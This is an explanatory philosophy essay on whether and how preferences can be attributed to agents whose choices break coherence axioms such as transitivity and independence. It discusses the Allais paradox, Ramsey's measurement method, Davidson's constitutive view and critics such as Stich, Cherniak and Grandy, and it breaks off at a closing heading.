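# How to attribute preferences to agents whose choices violate coherence axioms

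## Choices, coherence axioms and two views of rationality

Preference attribution means working out what an agent prefers from its choices, its words or its inner workings. Economists do it when they estimate demand from purchases, psychologists do it when they ask volunteers to pick between gambles, and nearly everyone does it when choosing a present for someone. Most formal methods start by assuming that the agent's preferences are coherent, meaning that all its choices follow from a single ranking of the options from best to worst. But people, animals and computer programs regularly choose in ways that no single ranking could produce.

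Philosophers disagree about what to conclude when an agent's choices violate coherence axioms. Some hold that an agent whose attitudes are not largely coherent has no preferences. Others treat coherence as a starting assumption for interpreting agents, or as a standard that agents try to meet and often miss.

### The axioms

A choice is the event of an agent taking one of the options open to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Preferring coffee to tea fits this definition, but merely wanting coffee does not. An agent that finds X and Y equally good is indifferent between them, and one that finds X at least as good as Y "weakly prefers" X to Y.

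Coherence axioms are formal conditions on such comparisons. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. This seems less plausible when the options are unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) casts doubt on completeness with the example of ranking two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, which a reasonable person might be unable to do. It reports that most decision theorists settle for a weaker condition, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that allows an agent to have gaps in its preferences as long as it could fill them without violating the other axioms.

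Transitivity requires that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C, which rules out cyclic preferences. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that, however much she has already lost, there is always some sum small enough that she would pay it for the next swap. A collector who notices her losses and refuses to keep trading can't be exploited this way.

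Circular preferences can also have reasons behind them. In an example from the same encyclopedia, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is prettier, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is prettier. In each comparison, the other two colors seem equally pretty to her. None of these preferences looks foolish on its own. The circle is possible because her indifference is not transitive. The red ball in box 3 seems to her as pretty as the red balls in boxes 1 and 2, even though she finds the one in box 1 prettier than the one in box 2.

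If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that better options get higher numbers. At this stage, utilities represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 500.

Theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. This only works if the person values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

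The independence axiom applies when an agent that prefers X to Y is offered two lotteries. One gives X with some chance and otherwise Z, and the other gives Y with the same chance and otherwise Z. The axiom requires the agent to prefer the first lottery, whatever Z is, because Z is common to both.

A representation theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising a numerical quantity. In the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, the quantity is expected utility, and the axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and a technical continuity condition.

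Other theorems also derive the agent's degrees of belief from its preferences. These results explain why so many experiments test the axioms one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* points out that many of the axioms are individually necessary for the expected-utility description, so a clear violation of any one of those rules out the description. Even when the description fits, the theorems leave open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to its numbers.

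### Two awkward records

The most famous violation of independence, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, involves two choices. The first is between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second. Both choices can be represented as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, 89 of which pay the same amount whichever option is taken. The two choices differ only in that amount, which is a million in the first and nothing in the second.

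| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice: gamble | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| Second choice: 11% chance of a million | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second choice: 10% chance of five million | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the agent takes. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets. By independence, tickets 1 to 89 should make no difference, so anyone who takes the safe option in the first choice should take the 11% chance in the second.

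Algebra gives the same result. If u is utility, preferring the sure million means that u(1 million) > 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing). Subtracting 0.89 u(1 million) from both sides gives 0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing). The popular answer to the second choice implies the reverse inequality, so no assignment of utilities fits both choices, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

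The other record is simpler and made up. An agent repeatedly faces the same three pairs of options, choosing A over B in 65% of trials, B over C in 70%, and C over A in 60%. What does this agent prefer?

Going by majorities, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of utilities fits this cycle. It may have an ordinary ranking and sometimes choose by mistake, but each of the six possible rankings contradicts at least one of the majorities. The ranking A, then B, then C contradicts the fewest choices, and even it implies that 60% of the choices between C and A were mistakes. The agent may instead be indifferent and pick at random, though a 70% split over a few hundred trials would then be very unlikely. It might also be changing its mind between trials, or responding to something the experimenter overlooked, such as which option came first. Or there might be no fact about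 how it ranks the three. The percentages alone don't settle which explanation is right, partly because it is unclear what "prefer" means.

### Preference as a record of choice and as a state of mind

On the behavioural reading, "the agent prefers A to B" means that the agent chooses A over B, or would if it had the opportunity. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way, without any reference to mental states. On the mental reading, a preference is an attitude that helps cause the choice, something like a judgement that A is better than B or a stronger desire for A.

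Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, partly for its generality. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty and careful thought, and researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory that includes no claims about the mental causes of choice can cover all these cases, provided the choices are consistent.

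The more original part of her case concerns what preferences are about. Thoma's flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. He can explain this well: she likes the taste of coffee better, but she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. The attitudes in that explanation have simple objects, such as tasting coffee. In a decision-theoretic model with the options "coffee" and "tea", her choices would be inconsistent. To get a stable ranking, the modeller has to describe the outcomes in much more detail: this tea, with this much caffeine, before a meeting, without using up the last bag.

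Thoma doubts that people who choose without much reflection have attitudes towards anything so detailed. She concludes that a modeller does better to treat the fine-grained preferences as descriptions of people's choices, and then infer from the pattern of choices the simpler attitudes that explain them.

The case for reading preferences as mental states usually starts with the claim that preferences explain choices. If preferring coffee just is choosing coffee, then "she chose it because she preferred it" neither explains the choice nor gives a reason for it. Ordinary speech also supports this reading, since people who say they prefer coffee take themselves to be reporting an attitude. The philosopher Daniel Hausman accordingly defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, one that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant.

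Another argument comes from Richard Bradley, whose position Thoma (2019) discusses in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*. Bradley holds that only judgements and other mental states, not choices, can be consistent or inconsistent in the sense that matters to rationality. Thoma suggests a looser version of this view for theories of how agents ought to choose, in which preference should track how desirable an option is in light of all the agent's attitudes, even if the agent has never judged its desirability.

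According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists favour some version of the mental reading. Incoherent choices cause deeper trouble for this reading than for the behaviourist one. For a behaviourist, asking what the agent with the 65, 70 and 60 per cent prefers is asking for the most convenient summary of its choice record, and if a ranking summarises that record badly, some other model will have to do. Completeness isn't even at risk on this view, because the agent has to pick something. A mentalist thinks that a mental state explains the record, and so has to ask whether an agent that chooses in a circle has any such state.

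Mentalists will disagree about whether we can attribute preferences to an agent when no coherent model fits its choices. Functionalists hold that an agent has a preference if the preference plays the right role in a robust model of its choices, so without a coherent model they lose their grounds for attributing one. Someone who thinks of preferences as conscious judgements, or as brain processes that a scientist could trace independently, can still look for them in such an agent.

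### Constitutive and regulative

The names for the two main answers, constitutive and regulative, come from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), a principle is constitutive of experience if nothing could count as an experience of objects without it; Kant's examples include the principle that every event has a cause. A regulative principle guides inquiry without describing what the inquiry will find. For example, Kant thought scientists were right to look for ever fewer basic forces behind the variety of nature, but that it would be a mistake to treat the complete unity they seek as already known to exist. Writers on rationality borrow this contrast without adopting most of Kant's system.

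On the constitutive view, an agent must be largely coherent to have beliefs and preferences at all. The coherence need not be perfect, so a person who chooses inconsistently among three brands of jam still has preferences about everything else. The view's most influential advocate is the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intransitive preference to an intransitive relation of length. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) criticises a closely related view, which it calls the claim of inherent normativity. According to this claim, anyone who explains behaviour by the agent's reasons must hold the agent to norms of rationality, typically including transitivity and completeness.

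The regulative view comes in two versions that people often confuse. As a claim about method, it treats coherence as a working assumption that the interpreter may revise or drop on the evidence. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, describes such assumptions as useful, simplifying and falsifiable, much like the physicist's frictionless plane. In an example she takes from the sociologist Max Weber, an interpreter trying to understand a stock exchange panic first works out what traders would have done if they had been calm, then uses fear to explain the difference. This method doesn't require the interpreter to believe that traders are generally calm.

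The regulative view, read as a claim about norms, makes coherence a standard by which the agent tends to correct itself, though it often falls short. The philosopher Isaac Levi held a strict form of this view. Hinzen writes in *The mind we do not change* that Levi's agent tries to be rational and that Levi's theory of rationality has no predictive use. One can accept the method without the norm, or the norm without the method, because the method concerns the interpreter and the norm concerns the agent. For example, a biologist might assume transitivity when modelling a pigeon's choices without thinking the pigeon should be criticised for violating it.

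The two views differ in practice when a violation persists. Suppose the three-option agent completes another thousand trials, with the order of the options shuffled and every description checked, and the percentages don't change. On the constitutive view, this counts against the attribution. The interpreter should look again for a description of the options under which the choices make sense and, if they can't find one, stop saying that the agent ranks A, B and C.

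If coherence is a norm, the same result can count against the agent, whose preferences are incoherent. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) defends a verdict of this kind, arguing that psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret their subjects as irrational. The natural next step is to show the agent that its preferences form a cycle and see whether it wants to change anything.

If coherence is only a method, a violation counts against the interpreter's assumption. Transitivity did not work for this agent and these options, so the interpreter tries a model that doesn't require it. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, takes this view of the axiom in general, arguing that transitivity helps in some models and misleads in others, and that nobody can tell in advance which it will do. But a utility function depends on transitivity, so an interpreter who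 gives up the axiom needs another way to say how much the agent wants A.

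## The case that only coherent agents have preferences

The constitutive view grew out of a practical problem of measurement. Suppose a woman pays $5 for a bet that returns $11 if a certain horse wins. Perhaps she thinks the horse will probably win. Or perhaps she thinks it has little chance, but the prospect of $11 attracts her far more than the loss of $5 worries her. If we knew either how likely she thinks a win is or how she values the money, we could use her choice to learn something about the other. But we can't infer either from the choice alone.

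Von Neumann and Morgenstern had avoided the problem by assuming that the odds of each gamble were known. According to Lee, Davidson and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who ran experiments together in the 1950s, objected that an agent may not know the objective odds, if there are any. They instead used a method for working out beliefs and values together, which the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had devised in the 1920s.

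### Ramsey's method

The experimenter first looks for an event that the agent considers equally likely to happen or not. To test an event E, such as a thumbtack landing point up, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between two gambles. The first pays $11 if E happens and nothing otherwise, and the second pays $11 if E doesn't happen and nothing otherwise. An agent who thinks E more likely than not will prefer the first gamble, and one who thinks it less likely will prefer the second. If the agent is indifferent, she must assign E a probability of one half.

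Let p be her probability for E and u her utility. Indifference means p·u($11) + (1 − p)·u($0) = p·u($0) + (1 − p)·u($11), which simplifies to (2p − 1)(u($11) − u($0)) = 0. If she values $11 and $0 differently, p must be ½, so the experimenter can infer p without knowing how much she wants the $11.

With such an event, the experimenter can compare differences in utility. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives x if E happens and y if not, and a gamble that gives w if E happens and z if not. The probabilities of one half cancel, leaving u(x) + u(y) = u(w) + u(z). So going from w to x changes her utility by as much as going from y to z.

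The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set u($0) = 0 and u($11) = 1. The table shows the calculation for some invented answers.

| She is indifferent between | and | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $11 if E, otherwise nothing | $4 for certain | u($4) = 0.5 |
| $20 if E, otherwise nothing | $11 if E, otherwise $4 | u($20) = 1.5 |
| $20 if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing | $4 for certain | her probability of rain is 1/3 |

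The steps from nothing to $4, from $4 to $11 and from $11 to $20 are equal for her, although they add $4, $7 and $9. The experimenter can then use this scale to measure her beliefs, as in the last row, where 1.5 times the probability of rain must equal 0.5.

All of this assumes that she maximises expected utility, that $11 is worth the same to her in every gamble, and that her preferences are transitive. Suppose she were indifferent between the first gamble in the table and $4, and also between that gamble and $6, but preferred $6 to $4. Then $4 and $6 would both have a utility of 0.5, even though her preference for $6 would require it to have a higher utility than $4.

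These assumptions were still hypotheses in *Decision Making* (1957), which Davidson and Suppes wrote with the psychologist Sidney Siegel. According to Lee, the book treats transitivity and stable values as great simplifications, to be tested by observing a person's decisions. If the predictions failed, the experimenters would have to revise the formal model, the way they applied it, or both. But they saw a practical difficulty, since nobody can test the structure of a person's preferences if those preferences change during the test.

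### Six sessions of choices

That difficulty became serious in other experiments, which Davidson ran with Merrill Carlsmith. Their subjects received no reward or feedback, yet their intransitive choices gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. Davidson and Carlsmith also pooled each subject's choices over all the trials and assumed that, in each pair, the subject really preferred whichever option he or she had chosen more often. On that assumption there were almost no inconsistencies.

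Davidson concluded that a theory like Ramsey's, which treats values as fixed, could not predict choices accurately even under carefully controlled conditions, because merely making choices altered later ones. He also thought that his subjects had consistent values from the start and got better at acting on them. He couldn't build a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

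The evidence that the values were there from the start is weaker than it looks, because the pooled choices included the later sessions, when people were already nearly consistent. Those sessions would have pulled the majorities towards a consistent pattern even if the subjects had begun with no settled ranking and formed one during the experiment. A better test would compare each person's majorities in the first session alone with their ranking in the sixth.

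Nor does pooling help with the three-option agent, whose majorities themselves form a cycle.

### The comparison with length

By the time he published "Psychology as Philosophy" in 1974, Davidson no longer treated coherence as a hypothesis. He took the experiments to illustrate how easily an interpreter can find a rational pattern in choices. If inconsistencies fade without any teaching, we tend to decide they were only apparent. His argument for going further, which Lee quotes extensively, compares preference with physical quantities such as length and weight.

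We can assign numbers to the lengths of rods only if our comparisons between them meet strict conditions. For example, if rod A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A has to be longer than C, because otherwise no three numbers could match the comparisons.

Davidson doesn't think that measuring another rod could refute these conditions, as it might refute an ordinary generalisation. If rod A seemed longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we would suspect that one had expanded in the heat, that someone had lined them up badly, or that we were comparing something other than length. His own example is weight. He finds it hard to describe any experiment that would persuade us that "heavier than" was not transitive. Physicists can measure length or mass only where the conditions hold.

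He then claims that preference is like weight in this respect. Ramsey's method also assigns numbers and needs a tight structure to assign them to. He concludes that the concepts of belief, desire, intention and action apply only where there is consistency and coherence. He doubts that we can clearly say what should convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at one time, without changing his mind. He grants that the case is less extreme for preference than for weight.

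The parallel needs support, since a person might have preferences that don't fit on a scale. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, supports it by appealing to how we tell one attitude from another. A belief that never inclined anyone who wanted to stay dry to take an umbrella would hardly be a belief that it is about to rain. Nobody can think that a piece of ice is melting without many other beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. If its connections with other attitudes make an attitude what it is, an agent can't lose all those connections and keep the attitude.

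This is also his reason for the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should attribute attitudes that make the agent largely rational and right. The interpreter starts by assuming the agent shares most of our beliefs and values, and departs from this assumption as evidence accumulates.

Davidson himself supplies a good test of the argument. A tenant can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each time the extra space costs relatively little. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because a difference of $400 outweighs the extra space. When a critic asks which of the three she would take, she says the large one, and explains that she prefers the small house to it only when the medium one isn't available. Davidson admits that it is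 hard to explain why this is irrational, and that proving she could be exploited would take many questionable assumptions. He answers that everyone who has attitudes already subscribes to the principles of decision theory, so a tenant who violates them goes against her own standards.

Anyone who gives this answer concedes that a cycle can be a local fault in someone who has preferences, which is a milder verdict than the one Davidson gave in 1974. To say that the tenant has gone against her standards, we first have to say that she prefers large to medium, medium to small and small to large. That description is easy to follow, and she has an intelligible reason for each preference.

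Davidson's restriction to a single time also matters because choices happen one after another. An interpreter determined not to attribute a cycle can always suppose that the agent changed its mind. Davidson finds inconsistency over time much less puzzling than inconsistency at a moment, and he treats a statistical mixture of rational and irrational acts as inconsistency over time. By that standard, the three-option agent's choices will never reveal a cycle at a single moment, however many trials it completes. The claim that nothing would clearly establish such a cycle therefore escapes refutation partly because a series of choices is the wrong sort of evidence. The tenant's preferences are harder to explain away because she states them all in one conversation.

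Suppes also disagreed with Davidson, who had argued that choices alone can't settle what someone has chosen. A man who takes an apple rather than a pear may want the red one, or the one on the left, and repeating the trial helps only if we know what he counts as the same option. Davidson concluded that a theory of preference has to include a theory of what the agent's words mean. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replies that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. Psychologists have learned a great deal about which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, without any words to interpret.

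Suppes also remarks that few matters have been investigated more thoroughly than the transitivity of preference. If transitivity is part of the concept of preference, it is hard to see what those experimenters were testing. A defender of Davidson could say that they were testing their descriptions of the options, and that a cycle shows only that a description was wrong. But the defender should also say how many descriptions have to fail before we can attribute the cycle to the agent.

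### Irrationality and the divided mind

If only coherent agents have attitudes, it is puzzling that people who plainly have them can be irrational. Davidson borrows an example from Freud in which a man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he worries that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Every step makes sense given what he believes and wants. Now suppose he had judged that, all things considered, going back was not worth the trouble, and went anyway. Explaining this by his wish to protect walkers makes it sound reasonable and leaves out that he overrode his own judgement, but saying that a blind force moved him leaves out that he acted for a reason.

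To explain such cases, Davidson looks for a mental state that causes another without being a reason for it. One person's mental state often affects another person's in this way. A gardener who wants a neighbour to visit grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. The gardener's wish caused the neighbour's curiosity but was not a reason for it. Davidson proposes that the same thing happens within one person, because the mind contains partly independent structures, each with its own supporting beliefs and desires, and a state in one can cause a state in another without justifying it. These structures may share most of their contents, and none has to be unconscious.

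Davidson's fullest example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has been discouraging. Carlos knows that the evidence points to another failure. Because the thought is painful, he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes that he will pass. But he remains aware of the evidence, since that awareness drives him to keep up the effort. In Davidson's account, Carlos has walled off his usual rule of believing whatever the total evidence best supports. Davidson thinks a person can believe that he will pass and also believe that he will fail, provided he never puts the two beliefs together, because nobody can knowingly believe an obvious contradiction.

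Dividing the mind saves the constitutive view by requiring more coherence of each part than of the whole person. The division could extend to preferences if several parts of an agent each rank A, B and C consistently and take turns choosing. But it could make the view too easy to defend, because without separate evidence for the parts, an interpreter could excuse any inconsistency by adding another part. Davidson places a boundary wherever he finds two beliefs in obvious conflict, and he doesn't say how many divisions a mind can have. He calls the boundaries conceptual aids, which we don't discover by introspection.

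Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, doubts that the parts of a mind must themselves be coherent. He describes a component of the mind, modelled on Freud's id, that fulfils wishes in highly irrational ways. Whether or not Freud was right, if such a component is scientifically possible, then rationality is not a precondition for having attitudes.

### Lewis and Dennett

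The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion from a theory of what words mean. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels reconstruct his argument in order to reject it. Lewis held that a theory implicitly defines its own terms by describing what the things it names do. For example, to be a gluon is to play the causal role that particle physics assigns to gluons. Whether gluons exist is a factual question, but if they do, they play that role by definition.

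Lewis thought "belief" and "desire" are terms of this kind. The theory behind them is folk psychology, the set of mostly unspoken generalisations we use to predict and explain each other's behaviour. According to folk psychology, people form beliefs by perceiving and reasoning, desire what they believe is valuable, and act on their beliefs and desires. If nothing in a creature plays these roles, it has no beliefs or desires.

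The rationality requirement is modest. Lewis wrote that folk psychology credits us with "a modicum of rationality", and he denied that having beliefs requires being an ideally rational economic agent. He later applied the requirement to communities rather than individuals, which allows for occasional individual exceptions.

Smithies and colleagues argue that even minimal rationality is too much to require for belief. Human irrationality differs only by degrees from more extreme forms, and they think we can conceive of whole communities whose members have beliefs without being minimally rational. They suggest that we also know belief from the inside, as a feeling of conviction. Their argument is only as good as our ability to judge what is conceivable, and it concerns belief. A matching argument about preference would need a feeling of preferring one thing to another that could persist in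 someone whose choices had nothing to do with it. That is harder to imagine than conviction without good reasoning, because we use the concept of preference largely to pick out what guides choice.

In Daniel Dennett's version, we predict what a person, an animal or a machine will do by taking the intentional stance towards it. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and expect it to act accordingly. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) attributes to Dennett the view that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires gets its meaning from this assumption of rationality. Dennett doesn't say that people have to be rational, but he does say that when someone avows contradictory beliefs, we can neither comfortably dismiss the avowals nor take them at face value, and no coherent description in terms of beliefs is left.

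The three-option agent does badly on this test. Someone who predicts that it will choose A over B is right 65% of the time, which is better than chance, but no single ranking predicts its more frequent choice in all three pairs.

### Stich's objection

Stich thinks this whole line of argument fails because psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and people plainly still have beliefs. One of his examples is a puzzle from the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Each of four cards has a mask over either its left half or its right half. Volunteers have to say which masks they would need to remove to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always comes with a circle on the right. They need to check the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right, since only those could break the rule. In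 one group of 128 university students, five gave the correct answer. The most common mistakes were to choose only the card with a circle on the left, or that card and the one with a circle on the right.

People can follow rules in some settings. When asked whether every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people got it right. But in the version with circles, many students still insisted that they had never needed to see the card they had ignored, even after they saw it and agreed that it broke the rule.

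According to Stich, we can easily say what these students believe. They believe that certain cards don't matter, and they defend that belief vigorously. If we could attribute beliefs only to fully rational people, this description would make no sense.

Dennett had also hinted that we can expect evolved creatures to be rational, because true beliefs help them survive. Stich answers with the psychologist John Garcia's experiments on rats. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that flavour afterwards, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. If most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with food, as Stich suspects, rats that react this way will usually be wrong about what made them ill. Natural selection could still favour the reaction,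 because eating poison is much worse than missing a harmless meal. But the rats' preferences could still be transitive, so the example counts more against an evolutionary guarantee of good reasoning than against coherent preferences.

A defender of the constitutive view can accept that the students made mistakes and ask how we recognised them. To say that a student is wrong about the cards, we have to assume that she knows what a circle is, understands the question and wants to answer it correctly. Stich says that the students understood the conditions of the problem. If enough of that background were missing, a student who named the wrong card would only be uttering a letter, not making a mistake about the rule. Davidson similarly argues that we can make sense of small disturbances against a shared background, but that large ones undermine our ability to describe what is going on in mental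 terms.

This is a good reply to the experiments. Smithies and colleagues, who reject the constitutive view, agree that the findings refute only a demand for perfect rationality, which hardly anyone defends. Even Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists best known for cataloguing such errors, held that mental shortcuts sometimes lead to reasonable judgements.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen wanted a stronger defence. He claimed that mistakes in reasoning are lapses of attention, memory and the like, and that the underlying ability is sound. Davidson similarly interpreted the imperfect choices in his own experiments as having consistent values behind them. Cohen argued that norms of reasoning can only be based on people's intuitions about particular inferences, so an accurate account of those intuitions must coincide with a correct theory of the norms. Stich replies that people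 may differ in their ability to reason as they differ in their grammar, and that Cohen can't say whose ability sets the norm. Smithies and colleagues find it hard to name any current research programme in the field that attributes all the errors to such lapses.

Stich also has a rival explanation of why blatant contradictions make us doubt an interpretation. He suggests that when we attribute beliefs and desires to something, we presuppose that it is like us in the relevant ways. We can describe mistakes that we can imagine making, but struggle to describe others. The students' errors fit this account as well as they fit Davidson's, but the two accounts differ about stranger agents. If coherence is what matters, a creature with bizarre but perfectly ordered desires should be easier to understand than the tenant whose preferences among houses form a circle. Stich's account predicts that the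 tenant is easier to understand, which seems closer to how people interpret each other.

### Every axiom, or coherence on the whole?

The more error the constitutive view allows, the less it implies about any particular error. Davidson accepts this, writing that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality and that nobody can settle in advance which departures from them we will be able to understand.

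Ramsey's method fails without exact axioms, so the comparison with length does support them, but only as conditions for putting preferences on a scale. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and the ranking alone doesn't show how much harder one is than another. If three minerals scratched each other in a circle, geologists couldn't rank those three, but they could still say that each scratched the next and that diamond scratched them all.

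Preferences can likewise meet some coherence conditions and fail others. No expected-utility scale fits the popular answers in the Allais problem, but someone who gives them may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all four gambles, and she certainly seems to prefer the sure million to its alternative. Theorists have also found ways to assign numbers to preferences that satisfy weaker axioms. The tenant doesn't even have a ranking of the three houses, but we can still report how she compares each pair.

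Davidson's argument about how we identify attitudes supports a weaker requirement than satisfying the coherence axioms. An attitude counts as a preference for coffee over tea only if it is connected with beliefs about what is in the cup, some reason for wanting coffee, and a tendency to reach for it. These connections don't specifically require transitivity or independence. A person's preferences can have all of them across thousands of options and still be cyclic over three others.

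So whether the argument applies to the three-option agent depends on what else the agent does. If A, B and C are jams, and the agent is a person whose other preferences are orderly, we can describe the inconsistency as a local muddle against the background of those other preferences. If the agent is a simple program that has never chosen among anything but A, B and C, there is no such background, and saying that it prefers A to B would add nothing to saying that it chose A in 65% of trials.

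## The case for coherence as a guide or a norm

Few of Davidson's critics think that an agent whose behaviour had no order would have preferences. They disagree with him about how much order is needed, what kind, and whether the requirement applies to the agent or the interpreter. Their positions range from still requiring some rationality for an agent to have attitudes to requiring nothing of the agent.

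### Some of the right inferences

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) uses a Sherlock Holmes story to show how well we predict people by attributing beliefs and desires to them. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches his opponent run to the hiding place. To predict this, Holmes only has to suppose that she wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. Pedestrians make similar assumptions about drivers when they step onto a crossing, and could be killed if they are wrong.

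Such predictions work only if people are rational enough to act on at least some of their beliefs. If believing something meant only being willing to affirm it, Holmes's opponent could believe that her photograph was about to burn, want to save it, and still stay in her chair, so nobody could use her beliefs to predict what she would do.

Perfect rationality is too strict a condition for attributing beliefs and desires to an agent. A perfectly rational agent would do everything that, by its own beliefs, would help satisfy its desires, and would draw every conclusion it needed to do so. Generations of mathematicians accepted the axioms of arithmetic and badly wanted to know whether they implied Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but could not work it out. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, those mathematicians would have had no beliefs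 about arithmetic, and nobody with limited time and memory would have beliefs about anything.

Cherniak concludes that an agent with beliefs and desires will attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that make sense in light of them, and will make some of the useful inferences and remove some of the contradictions. A man who lives below a dam, believes that rain will break it and sees that it is raining may fail to conclude that the dam will break. If he never drew conclusions of this kind, he would have no beliefs about the dam. An agent also must not do too many things that make no sense given its beliefs, because a creature that behaved at random would sooner or later do something to fit any belief we attributed to it.

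This view is still constitutive, but its lower threshold allows for cyclic preferences. Cherniak thinks Davidson's demand for transitivity is false of people, whose words and actions are often best explained by inconsistent preferences. He attributes some of this inconsistency to memory. A man might know that playing the trumpet will anger his landlord, and know that he is playing the trumpet, without having both thoughts at once. Not concluding that he will anger his landlord is then a smaller failure than if he had both thoughts in mind.

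A cycle of preferences can escape notice in the same way. Three options give only one set of three to check for a cycle, but a hundred options give 161,700, too many for anyone to check. Failing to notice is therefore a good excuse for a cycle scattered among many options, but a poor one when the agent has the whole cycle in view. An agent that faces the same three pairs over hundreds of trials can hardly use this excuse unless it forgets each trial before the next.

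Dennett asked what could fix the threshold if it lies short of perfection. Cherniak answers that it depends on the creature's psychology, especially which inferences it finds easy and which beliefs it is likely to recall together. This makes the threshold vague, but a vague standard can still be useful, just as it is useful to warn someone that an antique chair is fragile without measuring how fragile. The answer works well for adult humans, because we already know their abilities. It is harder to apply to an unfamiliar agent, because we would need to know its psychology before attributing beliefs to it, and attributing beliefs is one of the main ways we learn about a creature's psychology.

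### The errors we would make ourselves

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute to an agent the errors she would make in the agent's place. Gibson contrasts this principle with Davidson's principle of charity.

Suppose a man looks at a ketch, a sailing boat with two masts, and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with the second mast further back. An interpreter who only tried to maximise the number of his true beliefs would decide that he uses "yawl" to mean ketch. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity asks what she would have said in his position. If someone had disguised the boat, or a normally reliable friend had taught her the wrong word, she would have made the same mistake, so she attributes a false belief to him. Davidson, whose example this is, also allows for a false belief in such circumstances. In practice,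 his principle of charity and the principle of humanity often agree.

Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, takes from Dennett a distinction between attributing the attitudes an agent ought to have and attributing those one would have oneself. The two approaches give different results when an agent makes an error that has no good excuse. If transitivity is a norm, the tenant whose preferences among three houses form a circle ought not to have those preferences. But many of us would have them if we faced the same rents, which is enough to attribute them under Grandy's principle.

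The principle is less helpful with agents unlike us. An interpreter who can imagine renting the medium house can't easily imagine being a pigeon, and a simple program may have no point of view to imagine. Two interpreters with different weaknesses could also judge the same choices differently.

### A standard that the agent accepts

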